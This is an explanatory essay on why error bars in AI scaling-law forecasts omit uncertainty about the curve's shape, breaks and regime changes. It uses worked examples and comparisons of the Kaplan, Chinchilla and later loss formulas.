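# Uncertainty about the shape of the curve in AI scaling forecasts

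## What a scaling forecast's error bar leaves out

AI models tend to improve in a regular way as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. A scaling law is a formula that describes this pattern. Researchers train a series of small models, measure how well each one performs, and fit a curve to the results. They can then extend the curve to estimate how well a model ten or a thousand times larger would perform, before anyone pays to train it. Forecasters use the same technique with dates on the horizontal axis to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in a year or in five.

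In scaling forecasts, performance usually means loss, a measure of a model's prediction error on text outside its training data. Lower loss is better. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data, or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training).

Careful forecasters include an error bar, but they nearly always calculate it by assuming that their chosen curve has the right shape. The bar covers noise in the training runs and imprecision in the curve's constants, but not the chance that a different curve is correct, that the trend bends past the last data point, or that developers start building models in a new way. The omitted uncertainty may be negligible over a short extrapolation, but over a long one it can be larger than all the uncertainty the bar includes.

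### Power laws, with and without a floor

The simplest scaling law is a pure power law:

L = A · C^(−b)

The power law is L = A · C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from their runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − b · log C, a straight line with slope −b, which is why scaling plots have logarithmic axes. The exponents are small. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss requires roughly a million (2^20) times the compute.

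A pure power law sends the loss all the way to zero if compute keeps growing. For language that can't be right, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. So most researchers add a floor:

L = E + A · C^(−b)

According to the formula, no amount of scale can remove the loss E, which many papers call the irreducible loss. Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that the excess loss, L − E, falls along a straight line on log-log axes. The loss itself follows a curve that gradually flattens towards E.

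Over a few factors of ten, a power law with a floor is very hard to tell apart from one without. On a log-log plot, the steepness of the curve with a floor equals the exponent b times the share of the loss that lies above the floor, (L − E)/L, where L is the loss and E is the floor. While most of the loss is above the floor, that share changes slowly, so the curve looks almost straight. Zhao and Ren add that a single exponent describes only the middle of the curve. With very little data, the loss stays on a plateau where the model does no better than a best guess, and with a great deal of data it levels off near the floor.

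Published laws often have two inputs. The most widely used formula, named after the Chinchilla language model, is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the quantity of data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer always divides compute between the two in the best proportion, this formula reduces to the one-input law with a floor, whose exponent is αβ/(α + β). The one-input law is enough to show what goes wrong with error bars.

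### What the usual interval covers

Statisticians distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals, and Chatfield (1998) insists on the distinction in *Prediction Intervals*. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the slope of the curve or its height at a given scale. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future result with a stated probability, such as 95%. The prediction interval is wider because a new result has its own noise. Coverage is the share of results that fell inside their intervals. If a forecaster's 95% intervals have 70% coverage, they are too narrow, whatever formula was used.

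Plenty of scaling forecasts have no interval at all. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes this complaint about several of the field's best-known extrapolation papers. Where an interval does exist, the recipe is often the one in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025). The analyst fits the curve and estimates the covariance of its constants, meaning how uncertain each one is and how their errors move together. Next comes J, a list of how much the extrapolated prediction would shift if each constant changed slightly. The variance of the prediction is then

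σ² = Jᵀ · Cov(θ̂) · J

and the interval is the prediction plus or minus σ times a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. All of the width comes from doubt about the constants θ̂. The shape of the curve enters as a given. (The noise of a new run is missing too, so this is strictly a confidence interval.)

Some recent papers state what their intervals leave out. In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fitted a Chinchilla-style law to AI models that simulate stock-market orders and described their intervals as "conditional on the observed (N, D) grid and the assumed scaling-law form". Zhao and Ren illustrate extrapolation with a 90% band that is "conditional on the floor and power-law model". The intervals in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) account for fewer sources of uncertainty. They hold the fitted laws fixed and reflect only the choice of held-out results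 used for scoring, and the paper warns that they "do not include uncertainty from training seeds or fitting the laws". Two of these warnings are in appendices and the other is in a figure caption, so readers who look only at the headline numbers could easily miss them.

### Four runs and a forecast

Suppose a lab trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, so that their scales in decades of compute are u = 0, 1, 2, 3. The true loss, L = 1.5 + 2.5 · 0.8107^u, has a floor of 1.5, and by luck the four measurements contain no noise. The lab doesn't know about the floor or the lack of noise. It allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1% and fits a straight line on log-log axes.

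| Decades of compute (u) | Measured loss | Straight-line fit | Measured relative to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.98 | +0.5% |
| 1 | 3.53 | 3.55 | −0.5% |
| 2 | 3.14 | 3.16 | −0.5% |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.82 | +0.5% |

The natural logarithms of the four losses are 1.386, 1.260, 1.145 and 1.041. Their average is 1.208, at an average scale ū of 1.5. To get the slope, the lab multiplies each log loss by its scale's signed distance from ū, sums the products, and divides by the sum of the squared distances, S = 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The slope is −0.1151 per decade, equivalent to b = 0.05.

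The lab wants a forecast three decades beyond its largest run, at v = 6. That is 4.5 decades from the average scale, so the predicted log loss is 1.208 − 0.1151 × 4.5 = 0.690, which is a loss of 1.99. The standard error of a new result at v is

σ · √(1 + 1/n + (v − ū)²/S) = 0.01 · √(1 + 0.25 + 4.05) = 0.0230

Under the root, the 1 comes from noise in the new run, the 0.25 from uncertainty about the line's height, and the 4.05 from uncertainty about its slope, which is by far the largest term at this distance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.645 to 0.735 in logs, or from 1.91 to 2.09 when converted back. Chatfield points out that the converted interval keeps its stated probability.

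The true loss at u = 6 is 2.21, about 4.5 standard errors above the forecast. If the straight line were right, a miss that large should happen less than once in 100,000 forecasts. A lab with no prior figure for the noise would do slightly better. It would estimate the noise from the misses (0.77%) and, with so few data points, replace 1.96 with the t value of 4.30. Its interval would be 1.85 to 2.15, which still excludes 2.21.

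No standard test would have warned the lab by rejecting the straight line. Zhao and Ren recommend checking the misses for a trend before committing a larger budget, and the misses here run above, below, below and above the line, as they would if the curve were flattening. But they are half the size of the assumed noise. Their squares add up to 1.2 times the noise variance, while noise alone would typically give 2.

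Lourie and colleagues show how much an extrapolation depends on each run by writing the predicted log loss as a weighted sum of the measured ones. In this example the weights are −1.10, −0.20, 0.70 and 1.60, from the smallest run to the largest, so a 1% error in the largest run moves the forecast by 1.6%. The negative weight on the smallest run also matters, because errors in small runs tend to go one way. Small models are more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried random settings, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor settings make a small model's loss too high, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too low, a bias that symmetric 1% noise doesn't describe.

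If the lab instead fits the correct curve, which has a floor, to the same four runs, it predicts 2.21. The same kind of calculation then gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.6, about three and a half times as wide in log terms as the straight line's, because four runs hardly constrain the floor. The straight line's interval was narrow because fitting a straight line assumes a floor of zero, and the lab mistook that assumption for precision. The same problem occurs with real data. Lourie and colleagues compared scaling laws fitted to independent samples, each of 128 runs at 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but diverged further out because the estimated floors varied so much.

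A popular alternative to the formula is the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the data to see how much the fit varies. Zhang and colleagues fitted their law to 20 runs, drew at random from the gaps between measured and fitted losses, added those gaps back to the fitted values to make an artificial data set, and refitted the law. They did this 2,000 times. In the four-run example, the bootstrap does worse than the formula. All the gaps are about half a percent, so even the most extreme draw moves the forecast by only 2%, and every refit predicts a loss between 1.96 and 2.03. Every refit is also a straight line, so none of them can show the floor. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) warn against using the bootstrap for prediction, partly because it misses "a systematic offset caused by a misspecified form".

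### Uncertainty within a curve and between curves

The standard terms come from Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995). Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the values of a curve's constants, assuming the curve has the right shape. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the shape itself, including whether it bends or stops applying. Draper observes that analysts usually search the data for one best structure, then proceed as if it were known to be correct. In Bayesian terms, this gives one structure a probability of 1 and all others 0. Chatfield calls this illogical, since an analyst who searches for the best-fitting curve has already admitted to not knowing the true one.

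Draper's remedy is to average the forecasts of several structures, each weighted by its probability, and the variance of such an average splits neatly in two. If curve k has weight p_k, predicts m_k and has variance v_k, and m̄ is the weighted average prediction, then

total variance = Σ p_k · v_k + Σ p_k · (m_k − m̄)²

The sum on the left is the average variance within each curve, and the sum on the right is the variance between the curves' predictions. The usual error bar includes only the within-curve variance of the one curve the analyst picked.

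In the four-run example, the straight line predicts 0.690 in log units with a variance of 0.0005, and the floor curve predicts 0.793 with a variance of 0.0067. With equal weight on each, the average within-curve variance is 0.0036, the between-curve variance is 0.0026, and the total is about 0.0063. (Choosing good weights is hard, as discussed later under averaging.) The lab reported only the straight line's variance, which is about 8% of that total. An interval based on the total variance would run from roughly 1.8 to 2.45 and would contain the true value. It would also be much less useful for planning, which may be partly why people don't publish such intervals.

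### A wrong shape, a break, a change of regime

Structural failures come in at least three kinds, and they differ in what a forecaster could have known.

The four-run example assumes the wrong smooth shape. The true curve has no sudden turn, and its bend is already present in the data but too faint to see. More data can do harm as well as help here. With 25 runs at each of the four scales, the 95% confidence interval for the line's height at u = 6 would shrink to between 1.98 and 2.01, which is a precise estimate of the wrong number. But the noise in each average would also drop to 0.2%, so anyone who checked the fit would notice misses of 0.5%.

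Bryant and Liu give a real example of refits that agree with each other and are all wrong. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to small networks that classify handwritten digits, trained with many passes over the same images. They then used it to predict the results of the runs with the most compute. In that setting a larger network can do worse because it memorises its training images, and the formula cannot represent this. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.4. Across 200 bootstrap refits, the log error varied only between 0.328 and 0.334.

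This kind of failure depends heavily on how far the forecast extrapolates. One decade past the data, the same flawed straight line predicts 2.51 with an interval of 2.43 to 2.59, which contains the true value of 2.58. At two decades, the true value falls outside the interval. So it isn't surprising that a single curve often predicts well over short distances when the training recipe stays the same. Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 366 million parameters and predicted the losses of their 1.27-billion-parameter runs with an average error of 0.53%. Lourie and colleagues extrapolated from 34 million to 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.005 bits per character. Both are held-out tests, in which researchers fit a curve to part of the data and score it on larger or later results they held back.

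A break is a point where the slope of a trend changes, gradually or sharply. If it lies beyond the largest run, the data contain no trace of it. Suppose the lab's four runs really did follow the straight line, and the slope then halved at u = 4. The loss at u = 6 would be 2.24, a slightly larger error than the floor caused, and repeating the runs at the four original scales would not have revealed the break. Formulas with breaks exist, but locating the break still requires data from around it.

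A change of regime is a break caused by a change in how people build, train or use AI models. Bryant and Liu state that a single fit holds only while the family of architectures, the distribution of training data and the training recipe stay fixed. Zhao and Ren note that changes in optimisation or data can change the curve itself. The new trend may be better or worse than the old one. Evidence of a coming change of regime is more likely to be in research papers and company plans than in the residuals of old runs, so a purely statistical error bar does not account for it.

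Forecasts in other fields have the same problem. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty in time-series forecasts: random error, the estimated constants, the choice of formula, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. According to the post, intervals generally include only the random error, and nominal 95% intervals from one common family of methods covered between 71% and 87% of held-out results.

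Draper's main example shows how expensive it can be to miss a change of regime. In 1980, Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum gathered 43 economists and energy experts to forecast the price of oil. They ran ten leading econometric systems under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth, and treated one scenario as the plausible middle case. Averaging the ten systems under that scenario gives a 1986 price of about $39, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The range included the disagreement between systems, which most scaling forecasts leave out, but it gave no weight to the other eleven scenarios, one of which looked fairly similar to what happened. Governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these. Chatfield reports that when Draper audited the sources of uncertainty in the oil forecasts, only about 20% of the variance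 came from the uncertainty that remains after choosing a single system, which is the kind analysts normally count.

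## Language-model loss: rival formulas fitted to the same training runs

A lab with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The best-known dispute about scaling laws was over which choice gives the lower loss. Two research teams each fitted formulas closely to their own training runs but gave very different advice.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted pure power laws with no floor. The loss fell as N^(−0.076) with model size, as D^(−0.095) with data and as C^(−0.050) with compute. One formula joined size and data:

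L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and data. To work out the best use of a compute budget C, they fitted a related formula with the number of training steps in place of the quantity of data. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the quantity of data only as C^0.27.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their fit was the original Chinchilla formula:

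L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

From this formula and two other methods they concluded that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, each as about C^0.5.

With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the two recommended model sizes differ by about a factor of five. Developers had mostly followed the earlier advice: GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large text collection and scored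 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on a broad exam-style benchmark. This showed that the earlier advice made models too large, but it couldn't establish the exponent relating model size to compute, because one pair of large runs is equally compatible with 0.50 and 0.46.

Formulas that fit the runs closely can give such different advice partly because the loss changes little near the best model size. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Small errors in the fitted losses can therefore change the apparent best size a lot.

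Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own laws had to fail, although the runs they fitted showed no sign of a bend. Their compute law had the loss falling as C^(−0.050). But they recommended increasing the training data so slowly as compute grew that their data law allowed the loss to fall only as about C^(−0.03). The two curves cross at roughly 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and the laws contradict each other beyond that point. Gopher's training budget of 5.8 × 10^23 operations was within that range.

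### Mostly the set-up

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed two features of the earlier experiments. The first was the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each update to the model and normally shrinks the updates towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues gave their runs the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and read off losses partway through. Those losses were too high because the updates hadn't yet shrunk, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. The second feature was the size of the models, many of which had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the later ones had more than 500 million.

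*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) describes two later explanations for the gap. Pearce and Song (2024) traced it to the way each team counted parameters, while Porian and colleagues (2024) traced it to the compute used by the last layer, the warm-up phase at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimiser.

How parameters are counted matters a lot for small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a model with 2 layers of width 128, one of the smallest shapes they plotted, the embeddings hold about 94% of all parameters. In a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, they hold about 5%. From the smaller model to the larger, the count without embeddings grows 3,750-fold, while the full count grows only about 220-fold. Leaving out the embeddings also makes compute appear to grow faster, but by less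 in proportion, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does when all parameters are counted.

None of these explanations involves the loss formula. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.73 by picking out the best model size at each budget, and 0.71 from their formula. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 and 0.49 by methods that need no loss formula, and 0.46 with one. Using a formula changed the exponent by 0.02 to 0.04 within each study, compared with a difference of 0.23 between the studies. This rough comparison suggests that the set-up explains most of the gap.

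Part of the disagreement about the best model size may still come from fitting straight lines to different stretches of a bent curve. These methods all assume that the best model size is a pure power law in compute. But when Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs separately, they got different slopes. They left this curvature out of their formula and warned that even smaller models might be best at large budgets.

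The set-up problem is in some ways worse for error bars than a wrong curve shape, because a bootstrap of Kaplan and colleagues' runs would have reused the same losses measured partway through training and the same parameter counts. A better formula fitted to those runs would have relied on them too.

### A range one thousandth wide

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated ranges for their exponents by refitting them to 100 samples, each containing 80% of their data, and reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles.

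| Method | Exponent for model size | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Best model size at nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Fitted loss formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The formula's range is about 70 times narrower than the one for nine fixed budgets, and it doesn't overlap with either of the others. If it accurately reflected the uncertainty, the other two methods would have to be wrong. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from the published figures and judged the published intervals implausibly narrow.

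The difference between exponents of 0.49 and 0.46 has a larger effect at greater scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, the fixed-budget method recommends 26.5 trillion tokens and the fitted formula 94.1 trillion. For ten trillion parameters, the figures are 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion. A planner who had only the formula and its range would have seen almost no uncertainty in the exponent, even though the two methods, applied to largely the same runs in the same paper, gave token counts that differed by a factor of three to five at these sizes.

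### A new formula on nine sets of runs

The replication also gave later researchers 245 of the Chinchilla runs, read off the published plots, on which to test rival formulas. In May 2026 Bryant and Liu tested formulas on these runs, four other published sets of language-model runs, and four sets of their own. They fitted each formula to the runs that used less compute and scored it on the tenth that used the most compute. They then repeated the test, holding out the runs that used the most data instead.

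Their own formula has eight fitted constants where Chinchilla's has five:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to every token. T is the number of tokens the model sees in training, counting repeats, and D is the number of different tokens. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model so large for its dataset that it memorises the data. The formula reduces to Chinchilla's when h is small, the data contain no repeats, and the memorising term is negligible.

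The score is the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.023 means a typical error of about 2.3%. On the Chinchilla runs, the Chinchilla formula scored 0.023 and the new formula 0.008. On the 400 runs from Farseer, a 2025 scaling study by Li and colleagues, the scores were 0.022 and 0.005. With Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.05, a 2.3% error in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute, and a 0.8% error to a factor of about 1.2.

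| Runs | Chinchilla formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (245 runs) | 0.023 (0.016 to 0.027) | 0.008 (0.005 to 0.012) |
| Porian and colleagues (238 runs) | 0.098 (0.071 to 0.125) | 0.063 (0.045 to 0.092) |
| Gadre and colleagues (35 runs) | 0.037 (0.013 to 0.060) | 0.014 (0.005 to 0.091) |
| Handwritten digits | 0.331 (0.328 to 0.334) | 0.127 (0.125 to 0.129) |
| TinyStories, small language models | 0.167 (0.134 to 0.222) | 0.183 (0.150 to 0.232) |

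The ranges in brackets come from a bootstrap in which Bryant and Liu scored all 200 refits on the same held-out runs. Each range covers the middle 95% of those scores, so it measures how much a formula's error depends on which runs went into the fit. It doesn't measure the effect of which runs they held out. It also isn't a prediction interval for a future model, which they calculate with a separate method based on past errors.

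On the Chinchilla runs the two ranges don't overlap, and the new formula had the lower error in all 200 resamples. On the Farseer runs its range was 0.004 to 0.007, and its error was again lower than the Chinchilla formula's in every resample. Across both kinds of test and all nine sets of runs, the new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. One exception was the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, where its error was 0.183, compared with 0.079 for a formula by Muennighoff and colleagues that discounts repeated data. The other was the digit runs with the most data, where its error was 0.137, compared with 0.124 for the Chinchilla formula.

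Bryant and Liu report that all 16 wins are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that claim deserves some suspicion because their test treats the 200 resamples as 200 independent experiments. On Porian and colleagues' runs, the new formula passed the test despite beating its closest rival in only 62% of resamples. With more resamples, almost any majority would pass. The set from Gadre and colleagues has only four held-out runs, and Bryant and Liu advise against reading much into narrow margins there.

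To find out why the new formula does better, Bryant and Liu removed its parts one at a time. Without the memorising term, its error rose from 0.008 to 0.021 on the high-compute Chinchilla runs, and from 0.005 to 0.020 on the Farseer runs, which is nearly as bad as the Chinchilla formula. But the models in both sets saw their data only once, so there is little reason to expect memorisation to dominate. In the Chinchilla fit, the term behaves as a second power law in the quantity of data, with a smaller exponent than the first, and it supplies 64% of h in the middle of the data. The extra flexibility clearly helps, but it would be a stretch to conclude that the formula explains why the loss bends.

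Bryant and Liu's formula is more flexible than Chinchilla's, but it was less accurate when they held out random fifths of the Chinchilla runs, so that most held-out runs lay between runs used for fitting. Its average error was 0.028, against 0.017 for Chinchilla's.

### Errors that depend on the ratio of data to parameters

Videau and colleagues, at Meta, found a more specific fault in the Chinchilla formula. It adds one term for size and one for data, which means that extra data brings the same improvement whatever the size of the model. They estimated slopes directly from the Farseer runs, without assuming a formula, and found an interaction: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. Their remedy, in August 2026, was one extra constant:

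L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other value, the effect of model size depends on the amount of data, much as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer runs and on 134 new runs.

The Chinchilla formula fitted the middle of the Farseer data well but was off by several percent at the corners, where a model had very little or very much data for its size. The errors had opposite signs at neighbouring corners, so they partly cancelled in an overall average. The usual measure of fit did not reveal these errors, as the formula explained 99.5% of the variance on random held-out runs within the range of the data. On the largest models, its average error was 1.48%, against 0.47% for the new formula.

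Another of their tests is closer to what labs do. They sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight most expensive runs in each, and fitted each formula once to all the cheaper runs.

| Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla formula | Skaling formula | Separate curve for each ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 7 | 1.52% | 0.45% | 1.32% |
| 10 to 40 | 3.47% | 0.88% | 0.77% |
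| 56 to 158 | 1.94% | 0.42% | 0.86% |

Here the Chinchilla formula did worst in the middle band, which contains the ratios that developers usually consider efficient. Where it goes wrong therefore depends on which runs go into the fit as well as on the ratio being predicted. The simplest method, shown in the last column, did well. It is an ordinary power law in compute with a floor, fitted separately at each ratio, and its average error over all 112 held-out runs was 0.99%. A lab that keeps its recipe and its ratio fixed may not need anything more elaborate, but it can't use such a curve to decide whether to change the ratio.

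The formulas disagree widely on the best ratio of training tokens to parameters at large budgets. Videau and colleagues extended both fits from the Farseer grid, whose most expensive run used 4.1 × 10^21 operations, to a budget of 2 × 10^25. At that budget, the Chinchilla formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while theirs recommends 20 to 40, as do their slope estimates when extended in a straight line. Their own runs show the opposite trend, with the best ratio rising with compute, so the low figure isn't a general rule either. They suspect that differences in training recipes explain some of this.

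Some of the trouble comes from the choice of runs. Many labs train every model in a series at one ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, and Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show what this does to a two-input formula. If D = kN in every run and the two exponents are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes

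L = E + (A + B · k^(−α)) · N^(−α)

The runs can determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. Suppose the floor is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3 and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Then A = 400 with B = 400 gives the same loss as A = 200 with B = 891 at every model size (2.82 at a billion parameters, for example), so more runs at that ratio cannot distinguish the two pairs. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts a loss of 2.66 for the billion-parameter model and the second predicts 2.46. Fitted exponents are rarely exactly equal, but they are often close. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the fit becomes less stable in proportion to the inverse square of the gap between the exponents.

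They trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, to see whether this matters in practice. Sets of runs with freely varied size and data predicted held-out results better than a set confined to twelve fixed ratios of the two in 97.3% of comparisons, across four formulas and five collections of text. They also checked 24 published sets of runs against a stability threshold; eleven passed, including Hoffmann and colleagues', and thirteen failed, most of them mildly. The experiments used very small models and one training recipe, so the size of the effect at a billion parameters is less certain than the algebra.

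This uncertainty is purely parametric. Even if the formula is right, the forecast can be badly wrong because the runs didn't contain the information needed to estimate the formula's parameters. The usual error bar would reveal this problem if anyone calculated it away from the training ratio, where it would be very wide.

### Is it just one poor formula?

The Chinchilla formula's defeat in the contests doesn't by itself establish that structural error is larger than parametric error. A lab that had started with a better formula would have avoided most of the error, so the lesson might simply be to stop using the old one.

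The better formulas differ from one another, however, and none is an agreed replacement for Chinchilla's. On the original Chinchilla runs, Videau and colleagues' formula was about as accurate as Chinchilla's, with errors of 1.28% against 1.16% on the largest models and 0.51% against 0.63% on the longest training. Bryant and Liu's formula had a third of the Chinchilla formula's error on the same collection, though with a different choice of held-out runs. On TinyStories, it was much less accurate than Chinchilla's. The formulas' fit to the runs used for fitting would have been little help in choosing between them. With all the Chinchilla runs in the fit, Bryant and Liu's formula had an error of 0.014 and the Chinchilla formula 0.018, a difference that a forecaster could reasonably have attributed to the three extra constants.

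The published scores also allow a crude comparison of structural and parametric uncertainty. If one formula's predictions are typically 2.3% from the results and another's are 0.8% away, the two sets of predictions must differ by at least 1.5%. Likewise, refits of the Chinchilla formula with errors of 1.6% and 2.7%, the two ends of its range, must differ by at least 1.1%. These minimums can't show which uncertainty is larger, but they do show that parametric uncertainty on the Chinchilla runs isn't negligible. On the handwritten digits, the choice of formula matters far more, with a minimum of 20% against less than 1%. The order is reversed on Gadre and colleagues' 35 runs, where changing the formula shifts the predictions by at least 2.3%, while resampling the runs shifts those of Bryant and Liu's formula by at least 8.6%. Structural error seems to dominate when there are many runs and the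 formula can't represent something in them, but parametric uncertainty can be much larger when there are only a few dozen runs.

The procedure used to fit a formula is another source of error. The Farseer formula is hard to fit because it has nine constants and lets the loss floor and the effect of data change with model size. In Bryant and Liu's tests on the Farseer runs, it came a close second to their own formula and well ahead of Chinchilla's. Videau and colleagues got mixed results on the same collection. The Farseer formula beat Chinchilla's in the test by tokens per parameter, and again when they fitted only a sparse set of low-compute runs. But when they fitted the full grid of runs, it was the worst of the three formulas in three of four comparisons. Its average error when extrapolating to more data was 4.13%, against 1.98% for Chinchilla's and 0.88% for their own. When they used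 the Farseer paper's own fitting procedure instead, the Farseer formula matched theirs on that test. The change of procedure made more difference there than the choice between the other two formulas.

That discrepancy is a reason for caution about all of these results, since the people who proposed each new formula also ran the comparison that it won. They could have favored it without cheating. People know their own formula best and fit it with the most care, and they could look at the published runs while deciding which terms to include. The held-out runs weren't used to fit the constants, but they may have influenced the formula's design. A comparison run by people with no formula of their own, on runs that nobody had yet seen, would be stronger evidence than any of these.

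The extrapolations are also short. The hardest shared test is seven Farseer runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as any run in the main collection. On those runs, Videau and colleagues' formula was off by an average of 2.31% and Chinchilla's by 2.46%, a difference well within the variation between refits. Yet Chinchilla's fit puts the floor at 0.45 and Videau and colleagues' fit puts it at 0.03, and each value varies by only 0.01 or 0.02 between refits. They don't believe the true floor is near zero. They explain that a lower k and a lower floor can offset each other, and that no run is large enough to separate the two.

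With their rounded constants, the two formulas give similar losses within the range of the data but different forecasts far beyond it. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, which is within that range, both give a loss of about 0.8. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1,500 times the compute of the largest run in the grid, the Chinchilla formula gives roughly 0.58 and the other roughly 0.47.

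## Curves with breaks

The formulas compared so far bend gradually, but a real trend can change slope over a short stretch. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, took a formula that astrophysicists use for such trends and applied it to AI. It joins several power laws end to end, with rounded corners:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is the loss, error rate or other score, and x is the quantity that grows, such as training compute or data. Each factor in the product adds one break. Without any breaks, the formula is the power law with a floor. With one break it has six constants:

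| Constant | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| a | Floor | 0 |
| b | Height of the curve | 4 |
| c₀ | Steepness before the break, on log-log axes | 0.05 |
| d₁ | Location of the break | 10,000 times the smallest run's compute |
| c₁ | Change in steepness at the break | −0.025 |
| f₁ | Sharpness of the break (smaller is sharper) | 0.5 |

Each further break needs its own d, c and f, so a law with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants.

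When x is far below d₁, the ratio x/d₁ is close to zero and the bracket is close to 1, so the factor barely changes the loss. When x is far above d₁, the 1 in the bracket is negligible and the factor becomes (x/d₁)^(−c₁), which changes the exponent from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. A positive c₁ makes the curve steeper and a negative one makes it flatter. If the floor is zero, the two straight segments meet at a loss of b · d₁^(−c₀), or 2.52 in the example. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) uses this quantity to measure the loss at which a language model's progress slows early in training.

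### What the runs before a break reveal

Suppose the curve for the earlier lab, with its four runs and 1% noise, again breaks at u = 4, one decade past the largest run. The steepness might halve there, as before (c₁ = −0.025), or double (c₁ = 0.05).

| Decades of compute (u) | No break | Steepness halves | Steepness doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| 1 | 3.565 | 3.565 | 3.565 |
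| 2 | 3.177 | 3.177 | 3.177 |
| 3 | 2.832 | 2.832 | 2.831 |
| 4 | 2.524 | 2.546 | 2.480 |
| 5 | 2.249 | 2.383 | 2.004 |
| 6 | 2.005 | 2.249 | 1.592 |

At the largest run, the halving curve is only 0.012% above the unbroken one. To tell them apart by two standard errors, the lab would have to repeat that run about 26,000 times, even if it already knew every other constant. At u = 4, where the gap is 0.87%, five or six runs would be enough.

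Well before the break, the factor is approximately 1 − c₁ · f₁ · (x/d₁)^(1/f₁), and its deviation from 1 is the trace of the break. With f₁ = 0.5, the trace shrinks a hundredfold for every tenfold decrease in x/d₁. A break at ten times the scale, with a change in steepness a hundred times larger, would therefore leave the same trace. Even with a perfect measurement of the trace, the lab could determine only a combination of the break's size and location. Gentler breaks are easier to detect early. With f₁ = 1, the gap at the largest run is 0.24%, and about 70 repeats would be enough to detect it.

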